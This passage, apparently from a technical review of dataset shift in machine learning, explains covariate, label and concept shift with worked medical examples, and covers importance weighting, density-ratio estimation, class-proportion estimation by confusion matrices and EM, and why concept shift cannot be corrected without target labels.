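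*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes other methods, which look for components of the input that have the same distribution in the training and target data. These methods may discard the best input when class proportions differ. For example, a reliable sign of disease should be more common where the disease is more common, so its distribution would differ between the two datasets.

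### Measuring a shift instead of naming it

Real shifts often combine several types, and naming the types does not show how large the shift is. Webb's group first tried to define the usual words for drift, such as "abrupt" and "gradual". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) concludes that these descriptions need subjective thresholds and seem to assume that drift always occurs between periods of stability. It proposes measuring drift instead, by its magnitude, duration, rate and the length of the path that the distribution travels.

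In their later paper, Webb and colleagues apply total variation distance separately to P(x), P(y), P(y|x) and P(x|y). For the two conditional distributions, they average the distance over the values of the condition. In the notation used here, the change in P(y|x) is

σ(Y|X) = Σ ½[P(x) + Q(x)] · ½ Σ |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

where the outer sum runs over inputs and the inner one over outcomes. They tried these measures on Australian electricity data, comparing the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it. The change in the inputs jumped on 2 May 1997, when trial trading between states began. Most of it came from three of the five inputs (the Victorian price, Victorian demand and the power transferred between states), all of which had been constant until then. Class proportions changed little.

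Their data on airline flights show why the time scale matters. During the first two weeks, the inputs changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little from one week to the next. The inputs would therefore shift every weekend for a batch model trained only on weekday flights, but not for one trained on whole weeks. Neither measurement explains what produced the change or whether it will happen again.

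### Diagrams of what may change

Meelis Kull and Peter Flach presented another classification, *Patterns of Dataset Shift*, at a 2014 workshop in Nancy. *Report of the First International Workshop on Learning over Multiple Contexts*, by Ferri, Flach and Lachiche, describes the workshop's theme as the generalisation and reuse of models over multiple contexts. Someone developing a model for reuse may not know all the target contexts in advance, so it helps to work out which parts of the process could differ.

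*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses selection diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra node points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between places. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the data, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The extra node points to aspirin use because prescribing habits vary between hospitals.

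Suppose, for example, that half of the patients at each of two hospitals smoke, and that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those not taking aspirin have chest pain, as do 40% of those taking it. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%. At the first hospital, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers take aspirin. At the second, where most smokers get a different drug, 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers take aspirin.

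At the first hospital, 67% of patients with chest pain who take aspirin have cancer, compared with 43% of those with chest pain who don't. At the second, the figures are reversed. An ordinary model learns to predict cancer only for patients who have chest pain and take aspirin, because at the first hospital aspirin indicates that the patient probably smokes. Dropping aspirin from the inputs does not solve the problem, because aspirin also affects pain. The share of patients with pain who have cancer still differs between the hospitals, at 53% and 61%.

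Subbaswamy and colleagues instead calculate what the probability of cancer would be if somebody had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The "do" marks an imagined intervention, and the formula no longer includes the prescribing policy. For a patient with chest pain, the result is 57% with or without aspirin, so the rule becomes "predict cancer if there is pain".

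| Rule | Error at first hospital | Error at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model from the first hospital | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Model with the prescribing policy removed | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Best possible rule for that hospital | 21.5% | 18.0% |

The stable model is 2 points worse at the first hospital and 7 points better at the second. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) show in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* that this trade-off is general. Stable models protect against the worst case, but unstable ones can do better on average when shifts are modest. They also rank methods by how precisely they can remove an unreliable arrow from the diagram. Choosing a subset of inputs is the least precise method. An imagined intervention removes all the arrows into a variable, and a counterfactual calculation can remove just one.

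Diagrams can also represent biased selection. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) add the selection variable to the graph, where it can create an unstable path between an input and the outcome.

### One case under every scheme

The schemes describe the change in prescribing in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Description of the change |
|---|---|
| Standard types, treated as Y→X | Concept shift, since P(y) stays at 25% and P(x\|y) changes |
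| Standard types, treated as X→Y | Both factors change, so it has no name |
| Storkey's causes | No close match: the measurements and the share of smokers are the same |
| Schölkopf and colleagues | Outside their basic model, which excludes hidden common causes |
| Generalised target shift | Conditional shift, if the change obeys the restriction |
| Webb and colleagues | 0.08 in P(x), 0 in P(y), 0.14 in P(y\|x), 0.18 in P(x\|y) |
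| Selection diagram | The mechanism for prescribing aspirin changed |

Under the standard types, this is a concept shift or something worse, which suggests collecting new labels. But with the diagram, the developer can get within one point of the best possible error at the second hospital without any data from it. The diagram makes this possible by adding the knowledge that aspirin relieves pain equally well at both hospitals, that the cancer rate is the same, and that only the prescribing differs.

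### When the causal direction is unknown or mixed

That knowledge is often missing. Many problems also have no single causal direction. In the hospital example, chest pain is an effect of cancer, smoking would be a cause if anyone recorded it, and aspirin is neither. Schölkopf and colleagues had this difficulty when they sorted their datasets. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if even one input was an effect of the outcome or shared a hidden cause with it, and as causal if they believed the inputs mainly caused the outcome. Of the 31 regression datasets, 15 ended up in neither group.

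Mixed inputs are a serious objection to any scheme that begins by classifying a whole problem as X→Y or Y→X. They are less of a problem for diagrams, which show the causes of each variable separately. But someone has to draw the diagram, and data alone rarely determine it. With only two variables, tests of conditional independence cannot tell whether x causes y or y causes x. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the direction can usually be recovered if the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise, but not if the function is linear and the noise Gaussian. Inputs in medical imaging are far more complicated. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 82 studies, still lists uncertain causal graphs and hidden confounding among the open problems. It adds that whether deep networks recover causal structure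 or merely stable correlations is largely unverified.

A model that should be stable according to its diagram can fail if the diagram is wrong. The diagram here allowed for a change in prescribing but not in the proportion of smokers. Suppose that only 20% of patients at a third hospital smoke, and that doctors there prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking. The cancer rate falls to 16%, and the probability of cancer for a patient with chest pain is 43%, not 57%. The model would still predict cancer for every patient with pain and would be wrong about 57% of them, so predicting "no cancer" would be more accurate.

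Subbaswamy and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests checking how much a solution varies across the diagrams that fit the data. The disease marker example illustrates how this might work. If the share of people with the marker rises from 26% to 42%, it makes little difference to the rule whether the marker is a cause (covariate shift) or an effect (label shift). Among people with the marker, 69% are ill under covariate shift and 86% under label shift, so "ill" is the best prediction for them either way. If the share falls to 11.6%, the figures are 69% under covariate shift and 16% under label shift, so the developer has to know which assumption is right. Labels for about ten people with the marker would usually be enough to tell.

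## Reweighting: correcting changed inputs or changed class proportions

A developer who is confident that a shift is pure covariate shift or pure label shift can often correct for it using the labelled source data and some unlabelled target data. Most methods weight the source examples so that those more common in the target than in the source count for more.

### Why the weights work

A rule's target error is its average loss over Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x,y) turns this into an average over P:

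ε_Q(h) = Σ Q(x,y) · L(y, h(x)) = Σ P(x,y) · [Q(x,y) / P(x,y)] · L(y, h(x))

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. This step requires only that P(x,y) is above zero wherever Q(x,y) is. But a developer without target labels can't calculate the ratio, because, as Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, points out, the available data contain no information about Q(y|x). An assumption about the type of shift has to fill the gap. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are equal and cancel, which leaves

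w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Under label shift, P(x|y) and Q(x|y) cancel instead, which leaves

w(y) = Q(y) / P(y)

In the marker example, covariate shift occurred when the infection spread from 26% to 60% of people. Infected people in the source data therefore get a weight of 0.60/0.26 = 2.31, and uninfected people get 0.40/0.74 = 0.54. Among 1,000 people in the source, the rule y = x is wrong about 80 infected people who are healthy and 20 uninfected people who are ill. With the weights, these 100 mistakes count as 80 × 2.31 + 20 × 0.54, or about 195, so the estimated target error is 0.195. This matches the true target error, and calculating it required no diagnoses from the target population.

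In the screening programme, where the disease rate fell from 20% to 2%, each ill person gets a weight of 0.1 and each healthy person 1.225. The weighted error is 10% for y = x and 2% for calling everybody healthy. Both figures are correct, so a developer who trained on the weighted data would find the better rule.

Reweighting can give misleading error estimates when it is based on the wrong kind of shift. The screening programme also changed the share of people with the marker, from 26% to 11.6%. A developer who mistook this for covariate shift would weight people with the marker by 0.45 and people without it by 1.19. The developer would then conclude that the error rate of y = x had fallen to 6.0% and that the error rate of calling everybody healthy was 10.4%. The true rates are 10% and 2%, so the developer would choose the worse rule.

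### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals n, the number of source examples, if all the weights are the same. With weights of 2.31 and 0.54 it is about 62% of n, so 1,000 source examples give roughly the precision of 620 equally weighted ones. This is a rule of thumb, and the actual loss of precision depends on what the developer is estimating. Here the classifier makes most of its mistakes in the heavily weighted group, so the weighted error estimate is only about as precise as one from 400 labelled people in the target population.

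The effective sample size shrinks quickly when the target consists mainly of cases that were rare in the source. If only 1% of the source population had been infected instead of 26%, the 1,000 examples would have an effective sample size of about 28. Many small shifts can have the same effect. With ten independent markers, each rising in prevalence from 26% to 60%, the weights multiply and the effective sample size falls to about nine. This is a serious problem for images and text, which have thousands of inputs.

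Weighting fails for inputs outside the source's support. Suppose that 10% of the target population has caught a new strain of the infection that did not exist when the developer collected the source data, so there are no examples of it to weight more heavily. The weighted sum covers only the other 90% of people, and the true error could exceed it by anything from zero to ten percentage points. The lender with a strict cut-off has the same problem.

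### Estimating the ratio of the inputs

The marker takes only two values, so counting people is enough to find the weights. For more complicated inputs, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), like others, estimate the ratio between Q(x) and P(x) directly. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, they warn that estimating Q(x) and P(x) separately and dividing one by the other tends to work badly, because densities are hard to estimate in high dimensions.

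One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let s(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the target, when it is trained on n_P source inputs and n_Q target inputs. By Bayes' theorem,

Q(x) / P(x) = (n_P / n_Q) · s(x) / (1 − s(x))

If the developer pools 1,000 people from each population, 260 with the marker come from the source and 600 from the target. The classifier should then give odds of 600 to 260 for people with the marker, which is 2.31 again. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* argues that weights estimated with logistic regression aren't guaranteed to be correct. The formula is exact, but it needs accurate probabilities, and a classifier can separate two groups well while giving inaccurate probabilities. If it separates them perfectly, s(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere and the weights are useless, as they should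 be when the supports don't overlap.

Kernel mean matching finds the weights without a classifier. It converts each input into a long list of features, then finds weights that make the average features of the source equal to those of the target. With a single marker, the weights make infected people 60% of the weighted source. Chow notes that with a rich enough set of features (a "universal" kernel) and unlimited data, these weights are exactly Q(x)/P(x).

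According to Sugiyama and colleagues, the method gives weights only for the training inputs, so a developer can't easily test its settings on held-out data. Their own method, KLIEP, gives a weight for any input. It represents the ratio as a sum of smooth bumps, mostly placed where target inputs are common, and maximises the average logarithm of the ratio over the target inputs, while requiring the weights to average 1 over the source. For the marker, KLIEP maximises 0.60 log a + 0.40 log b subject to 0.26a + 0.74b = 1, which gives a = 2.31 and b = 0.54. A developer can choose the width of the bumps by checking the average logarithm on held-out target inputs, which need no labels. In simulations, KLIEP tended to give better estimates than the existing methods, including one based on logistic regression.

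Any error in the estimated ratio affects the model trained with it. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) presents a method intended to make the final model less sensitive to such errors.

### Shimodaira's case for weighting and Storkey's reply

Weights can help under covariate shift even though P(y|x), which most models try to learn, has not changed. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the standard explanation. If no model in the chosen family matches the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio. Equal weights, as in ordinary training, are best if the family does contain the true relation. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights are between these two.

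*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof that weights are unnecessary when the model family contains the true P(y|x). The proof uses the negative logarithm of the predicted probability as the loss. At each x, the true P(y|x) gives the lowest expected loss, and any other prediction does worse by the KL divergence between the two, which is never negative. A model that is best at every x is also best on average, however common each x is.

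In the marker example, weights make no difference to a model with a separate probability for each marker value, because everyone with the same marker value has the same weight. With or without weights, the model estimates that 69% of infected people and 2.7% of uninfected people are ill. But a model that must give everyone the same probability estimates 20% without weights. With them, it estimates 42.6%, the correct disease rate in the target.

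Storkey replies in his 2009 chapter that a sufficiently flexible model of P(y|x) needs no correction. On this view, a developer whose model fits badly should replace the model rather than reweight the data. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* answers this criticism without naming Storkey. Very flexible models have high variance, so in practice a developer needs a model of intermediate complexity. Developers usually choose one by comparing scores on held-out source data, but covariate shift biases those scores. The developer therefore needs the weights to choose the model, even if not to train it.

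This seems right to me only as a point about model selection. Both sides accept Shimodaira's mathematics, so they disagree mostly about how good real models are.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) qualifies Storkey's position by noting that most of the theory showing that flexible models can do without weights assumes that the model family contains the true relation. That assumption can fail for flexible models too, and the paper found no systematic study of what happens then. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) advises medical researchers, in line with Shimodaira's result, to reweight if the model is too constrained to fit well everywhere and otherwise to train as usual on enough data.

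### Choosing a model with weighted validation

Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) multiplies each held-out loss by Q(x)/P(x). By the identity above, the expected value of each weighted loss is the target error of a model trained on the remaining examples. If each split holds out a single example, the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. This is true for any loss, model or training method if the weights are correct.

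They tested the method by fitting a straight line to a curve that falls steeply around x = 1 and has turned upwards by x = 2. The 150 training inputs were centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2. An unweighted line follows the steep fall and predicts badly at the target inputs. A fully weighted line relies on the few training examples near 2, so its effective sample size, by the formula above, is only about ten.

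As a compromise, Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists this among the standard ways to stabilise weighted training. In the infection example, λ = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 62% to 88%. But the estimated error (after dividing by the total weight) is 14.5%, about halfway between the source error of 10% and the target error of 19.5%.

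In the straight-line experiment, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller chose λ from eleven values in each of 1,000 simulated datasets. Weighted cross-validation gave an average target error of 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best λ in hindsight, while ordinary cross-validation gave 0.356. The results were similar when they estimated the densities from data, which is much easier with a single input than with images.

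*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that choosing one λ ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best, so it combines models instead.

### Weights in deep networks

A network that classifies every training example correctly has a weighted training error of zero, whatever the weights are. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the ratios. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test photograph, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights but different random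 starting points. The first figure combines nine networks for each weighting, which probably makes it a little higher. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases showed the same pattern.

Byrd and Lipton's explanation draws on earlier theory about linear networks. Once a network has separated the classes, it can keep reducing its loss by making its predictions more extreme. In the linear case, the boundary then moves towards the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on how they are weighted. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, each restored some of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found relying on a penalty unsatisfactory, because the amount of correction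 then depends on the strength of something that has nothing to do with the shift.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the phenomenon formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, covering both how training proceeds and how well the model generalises. They also extended the explanation to methods that learn the weights together with the model.

These results do not rule out weighting for every deep network. The experiments weighted classes rather than inputs, and the effect of weighting faded only as the networks came to fit the whole training set, so stopping training earlier preserves some of it. Weighted validation also still works, because training does not drive held-out losses to zero. For label shift, a simpler option is to leave training unchanged and correct the model's outputs.

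### Correcting predictions for new class proportions

Many classifiers report a probability for each class. If the developer knows the new class proportions, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities:

Q(y|x) = w(y) P(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P(y′|x)

where w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) and the sum runs over all classes y′. In the screening programme, the weights of 0.1 and 1.225 turn the old model's 69% for a positive test into the correct 16%, with no retraining.

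*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A model trained on such data outputs probabilities based on a disease rate of 50%. The formula corrects these probabilities if a hospital knows the true disease rate, but hospitals often don't know it.

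One option is to avoid estimating the class proportions and use the rule with the lowest worst-case error across all possible proportions. In the marker example, this rule is y = x, which has an error of 10% at any disease rate. That is much worse than the best rule for the screening programme, which has an error of 2%. The alternative is to estimate the class proportions from unlabelled data.

### Estimating class proportions from predictions

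Under label shift, a fixed classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. It still detects 90% of ill people and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. If π is the new disease rate, the share of positive predictions must be

r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

In the screening programme r is 0.116, so π = (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.02.

With k classes, the same reasoning gives k linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the source probability that the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. If μ is the vector of each class's share of the target predictions, the class weights w satisfy Cw = μ, so w = C⁻¹μ. Epidemiologists used this idea in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues described a version of it as the standard procedure in 2002. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* called it black-box shift estimation, proved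 guarantees for it and applied it to image classifiers. The number of inputs doesn't matter, because the method uses only the predictions.

The classifier can be inaccurate, as long as its error rates are known. Suppose that a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease detects only half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients. In August it flags about 0.1% of patients, so it looks well calibrated. If it flags 5% in January, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.0005)/(0.5 − 0.0005), or about 10%.

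The method needs the label shift assumption, training examples of every class in the target, and a confusion matrix that can be inverted. The last condition fails if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart, and estimates become unstable as it gets close to failing. With 1,000 people in the screening programme, the standard error of the estimated disease rate is about 1.3 percentage points, which is large for a true rate of 2%. If the test detected 60% of ill people and gave false alarms for 40% of healthy ones, the standard error would be almost 8 points. The error bound in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* has the same form: the squared error in the weights is at most proportional to

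(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n and m are the numbers of source and target examples, and σ measures how close the confusion matrix is to being impossible to invert.

Sampling error can make an estimated class proportion negative. In about 5% of samples of 1,000 people from the screening programme, fewer than 10% would test positive, and the estimated disease rate would be below zero. With a negative weight, mistakes would lower the training loss, so the 2018 method replaces negative weights with zero. If the confusion matrix is too close to singular, the method makes no correction. Other remedies are to merge the classes that the classifier confuses or to use its predicted probabilities instead of its final decisions.

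The bound also depends on the size of the weights. If the disease rate is 20% in the source and 2% in the target, the effective sample size is 83% of the actual one. If the rates are reversed, it is only 38%, because the few ill people in the source must be given large weights. A developer who can choose which examples to label, but does not know the target's class proportions, should therefore include equal numbers from each class.

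### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens and colleagues proposed a second way to estimate the class proportions, which applies the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to the model's probabilities. It starts from the source proportions and uses the formula above to correct the probabilities for every target example. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of the class proportions, and repeats both steps with that estimate. Each new estimate makes the observed target inputs at least as likely as the previous estimate did.

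In the screening programme, the estimate starts at 20% and falls to 10.4%, 7.1% and 5.5% in the first three rounds. It reaches 2.7% after ten rounds and 2.2% after twenty, and continues towards 2%. Convergence is faster when the classes are easier to tell apart, and five rounds were always enough in the main simulation by Saerens and colleagues. They trained a neural network on equal numbers from two artificial classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 examples with different class proportions. The averages over ten runs include:

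| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true shares known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

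The EM estimates of extreme class proportions were several percentage points off, but the corrected predictions were almost as accurate as those made using the true proportions. When there was no shift, the correction reduced accuracy very little.

EM relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the marker model is overconfident and gives a 90% probability of disease for people with the marker and 1% for everybody else, when the true source figures are 69% and 2.7%. In the screening programme, EM would then estimate a disease rate of 9.6%. The confusion-matrix method would still estimate 2%, because the model's decisions are unchanged. A developer using EM should therefore first check the probabilities against held-out source labels.

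When the probabilities are good, EM uses information that a yes-or-no decision discards. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) cites a 2020 comparison by Garg and colleagues in which maximum likelihood methods such as EM often did better than black-box shift estimation. Chow's thesis proposes another estimator, SELSE, and proves that in large samples its error has the smallest variance within a family that includes nearly all existing methods. In experiments, SELSE's advantage was greatest when target examples far outnumbered source examples.

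How much unlabelled target data does all this require? Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, studied the best regret that any method can guarantee in the worst case, for two classes and without target labels. Apart from constants, it is

max( n_P^(−2α/(2α+d)), 1/n_Q )^((1+β)/2)

where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target examples, d is the number of inputs, α measures how smoothly the distribution of inputs varies within each class, and β is larger when fewer inputs are close calls. The first term is the difficulty of learning what each class looks like, and the second is the difficulty of estimating the class proportions. With ten inputs and α = 1, a million source examples make the first term 0.1, and about ten target examples are enough to make the second equally small. The constants can be large, as the screening programme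 shows, but the main obstacle is usually learning the classes. Maity and colleagues also proved that matching the distribution of predictions, as black-box shift estimation does, achieves the best possible rate.

### When the label shift assumption is wrong

Both methods can make predictions worse if P(x|y) has changed. The new laboratory reagent, for example, raised the share of positive tests to 42% without changing the disease rate of 20%. The confusion-matrix method would wrongly estimate a disease rate of (0.42 − 0.1)/0.8 = 40%. The correction would then raise the probability of illness after a positive test from 69% to 86%, when the true figure has fallen to 43%. With a single yes-or-no marker, this mistake can't be detected from the unlabelled data. Richer inputs allow a partial check, since the reweighted source inputs should resemble the target inputs if P(x|y) is unchanged.

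Several recent papers relax the assumption. Lang and Liu point out that the COVID-19 pandemic changed the distribution of symptoms even among people with a known disease. Their general conditional shift allows P(x|y) to change by a factor that depends on the input but is the same for every class:

Q(x|y) = P(x|y) · h(x)

This resembles the factorizable joint shift described earlier, which unlabelled data do not fully determine. Here, however, h must average to 1 within each class because Q(x|y) is a probability distribution. Lang and Liu prove that this constraint, together with conditions such as linearly independent class distributions, is enough to identify h and the new class proportions.

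With one yes-or-no marker, the only h that satisfies the restriction is 1 everywhere, which is ordinary label shift. A test with three possible results allows other choices of h. Suppose that a test comes back negative, unclear or positive for 70%, 20% and 10% of healthy people, and for 10%, 20% and 70% of ill people. At a new laboratory, unclear results become twice as common in both groups, and the other results become a quarter less common. If 20% of people are ill, 16.5% now test positive, and the confusion-matrix method, counting only clear positives, would estimate a disease rate of 10.8%. The maximum likelihood estimate is still 20%, and h cancels when the developer corrects the probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to estimate it. But if a disease acquires a new symptom that healthy people don't share, h differs between the classes and the assumption fails.

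Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, divide the inputs into group features x₁, such as age, and other features x₂, such as symptoms. They assume label shift only within each group:

Q(x₂ | y, x₁) = P(x₂ | y, x₁)

The mix of ages and the disease rate at each age may both change, and symptoms may differ between young and old patients. This is similar to sparse joint shift, but the developer has to specify in advance which features may change along with the labels. If the marker test works equally well at all ages, and 11.6% of young people and 34% of old people test positive, the confusion-matrix method gives disease rates of 2% and 30%. With many groups, each may have too few people for separate estimates. Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the importance weight for class y has the form exp(α_y + β_y · x₁), so that all groups contribute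 to estimating a few parameters.

The method fits a model of the outcome to the source labels, then chooses the parameters that best explain which inputs came from the source and which from the target. For this to work, x₂ must provide information about the outcome that x₁ does not. The method is also meant for models that rely on misleading associations, such as a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. The association between cows and grass can change without violating the assumption only if the developer records the background as a group feature.

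## Why concept shift cannot be corrected without target labels

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift work because part of the source distribution still holds in the target. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, and the source labels reflect the old relation. Unlabelled target data can't identify the new relation, because they contain information only about Q(x).

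### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the infection example, where 26% of people are infected, and wants to use it in two towns where 26% are also infected. In Town 1 nothing has changed, so 69% of infected people and 2.7% of uninfected people fall ill. In Town 2 these risks are reversed, so 31% of infected people and 97.3% of uninfected people fall ill. No real infection behaves like this, but it makes the arithmetic simple. Whatever a rule predicts for a given person, its chances of being wrong in the two towns add up to 1. The same is true of its error rates:

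ε₁(h) + ε₂(h) = 1

The rule y = x has an error of 10% in Town 1 and 90% in Town 2. Always answering "healthy" gives 20% and 80%, and tossing a coin gives 50% in both. No rule has an error below 50% in both towns, although each town has a rule that is wrong only 10% of the time. A better learning procedure would not help, even with unlimited unlabelled data, because it would receive the same source data and the same kind of unlabelled data in both towns, and nothing in those data would distinguish one town from the other.

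A less extreme shift causes the same problem. The preventive treatment in the earlier example lowered the risk for infected people from 69% to 30%. Without target labels, the developer doesn't know whether a town has adopted it. The rule y = x has a regret of 10.4 points if the town has, and "always healthy" has a regret of 10 points if it hasn't. Choosing between the two rules at random for each infected person gives a regret of about 5 points either way, and no procedure can guarantee a lower regret.

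As in the camera example, monitoring the inputs would not reveal such a change. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) prove that if two environments produce the same inputs, no test on unlabelled data can do better than chance at telling which labelling rule applies. A test that raised an alarm in 95% of samples from Town 2 would also do so in 95% of samples from Town 1. Monitoring the model's explanations doesn't help either, because they depend only on the model and its inputs, and neither has changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* gives an example of this.

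Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, a developer can estimate a model's accuracy on the target data only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift determine Q(y|x) uniquely. A developer who could do this could also work out the best rule. Their method estimates accuracy from the share of target examples on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set using source data. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. In the preventive treatment example, however, it would give the same estimate before and after the shift, although the true accuracy fell from 90% to 79.8%.

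A model can also return a set of possible answers when its prediction is uncertain. A set that contains every answer is never wrong, but useless. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of targets that look identical without labels, and show that any method reliable for every class in both must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them. They stress that this result applies to unrestricted shifts. Assuming covariate shift or label shift rules out most of the possible targets, which is why the methods in the previous section can work.

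### An omitted variable

Sometimes P(y|x) changes only because the model lacks an input, as with the unrecorded gene variant earlier. Suppose x = 1 means a person lives with someone who has an infectious disease, y = 1 means the person catches it, and c = 1 means the person is unvaccinated. Among people with an infected housemate, 80% of the unvaccinated and 20% of the vaccinated catch the disease. These risks never change, and vaccination is equally common among people with and without an infected housemate.

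When the developer collects the training data, 80% of people are unvaccinated. After a vaccination campaign, only 20% are. The probability that somebody with an infected housemate catches the disease is therefore:

Before: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

After: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

This is concept shift for a model whose only input is x. The share of people with an infected housemate hasn't changed, but the best prediction for them has switched from "ill" to "healthy". The old rule's error for these people rises from 32% to 68%.

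If the developer had recorded vaccination, the inputs would be x and c, and the shift would be covariate shift, because the campaign changed the mix of inputs but not P(y|x,c). Weighting unvaccinated people by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and vaccinated people by 0.8/0.2 = 4 turns the old 68% into the correct 32% without new labels. A model that uses both inputs predicts illness for unvaccinated people with an infected housemate. Among people with infected housemates, it is wrong 20% of the time both before and after the campaign.

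The developer needs to have recorded c alongside the source labels. Vaccination records from the target alone would not be enough, because the source data would not show how much vaccination changes the risk. Every relevant value of c must also occur in the source. For example, recording the year as an input would turn any concept shift between years into a covariate shift, because P(y|x, year) would never change, but a model trained on data from 2025 would have no examples from 2026.

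### Changes in definitions, measurements and behaviour

The labels can also change because somebody has redefined the outcome. Lamaakal and colleagues give the examples of a factory that revises its tolerance for defects and biologists who split one species into several. This is sometimes the easiest kind of concept shift to repair. If the factory kept the measurements of its old components, it can apply the new tolerance to them and retrain. The biologists would have to look at their old photographs again, because the old label doesn't show which of the new species each animal belongs to. Lamaakal and colleagues propose a method that uses the text of the new definition to describe what has changed and a small number of newly labelled images to help locate the new boundary.

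Changes in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, describes the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes. The codes in the two systems do not correspond one to one, so a code used as a model input may cover a different group of patients after the switch.

People may also change their behaviour because of the model. If applicants learn that a lender prefers people with few credit cards, some will cancel a card before applying. This doesn't make them more likely to repay, so having few cards becomes a weaker sign of reliability. Researchers call this problem strategic classification.

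### When a prediction changes the outcome

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the distribution it is meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) considers the case in which predictions affect only the outcome. For example, if a model predicts heart disease, the patient may get treatment that prevents it, but the patient's age and smoking history stay the same, so the shift the model causes is pure concept shift.

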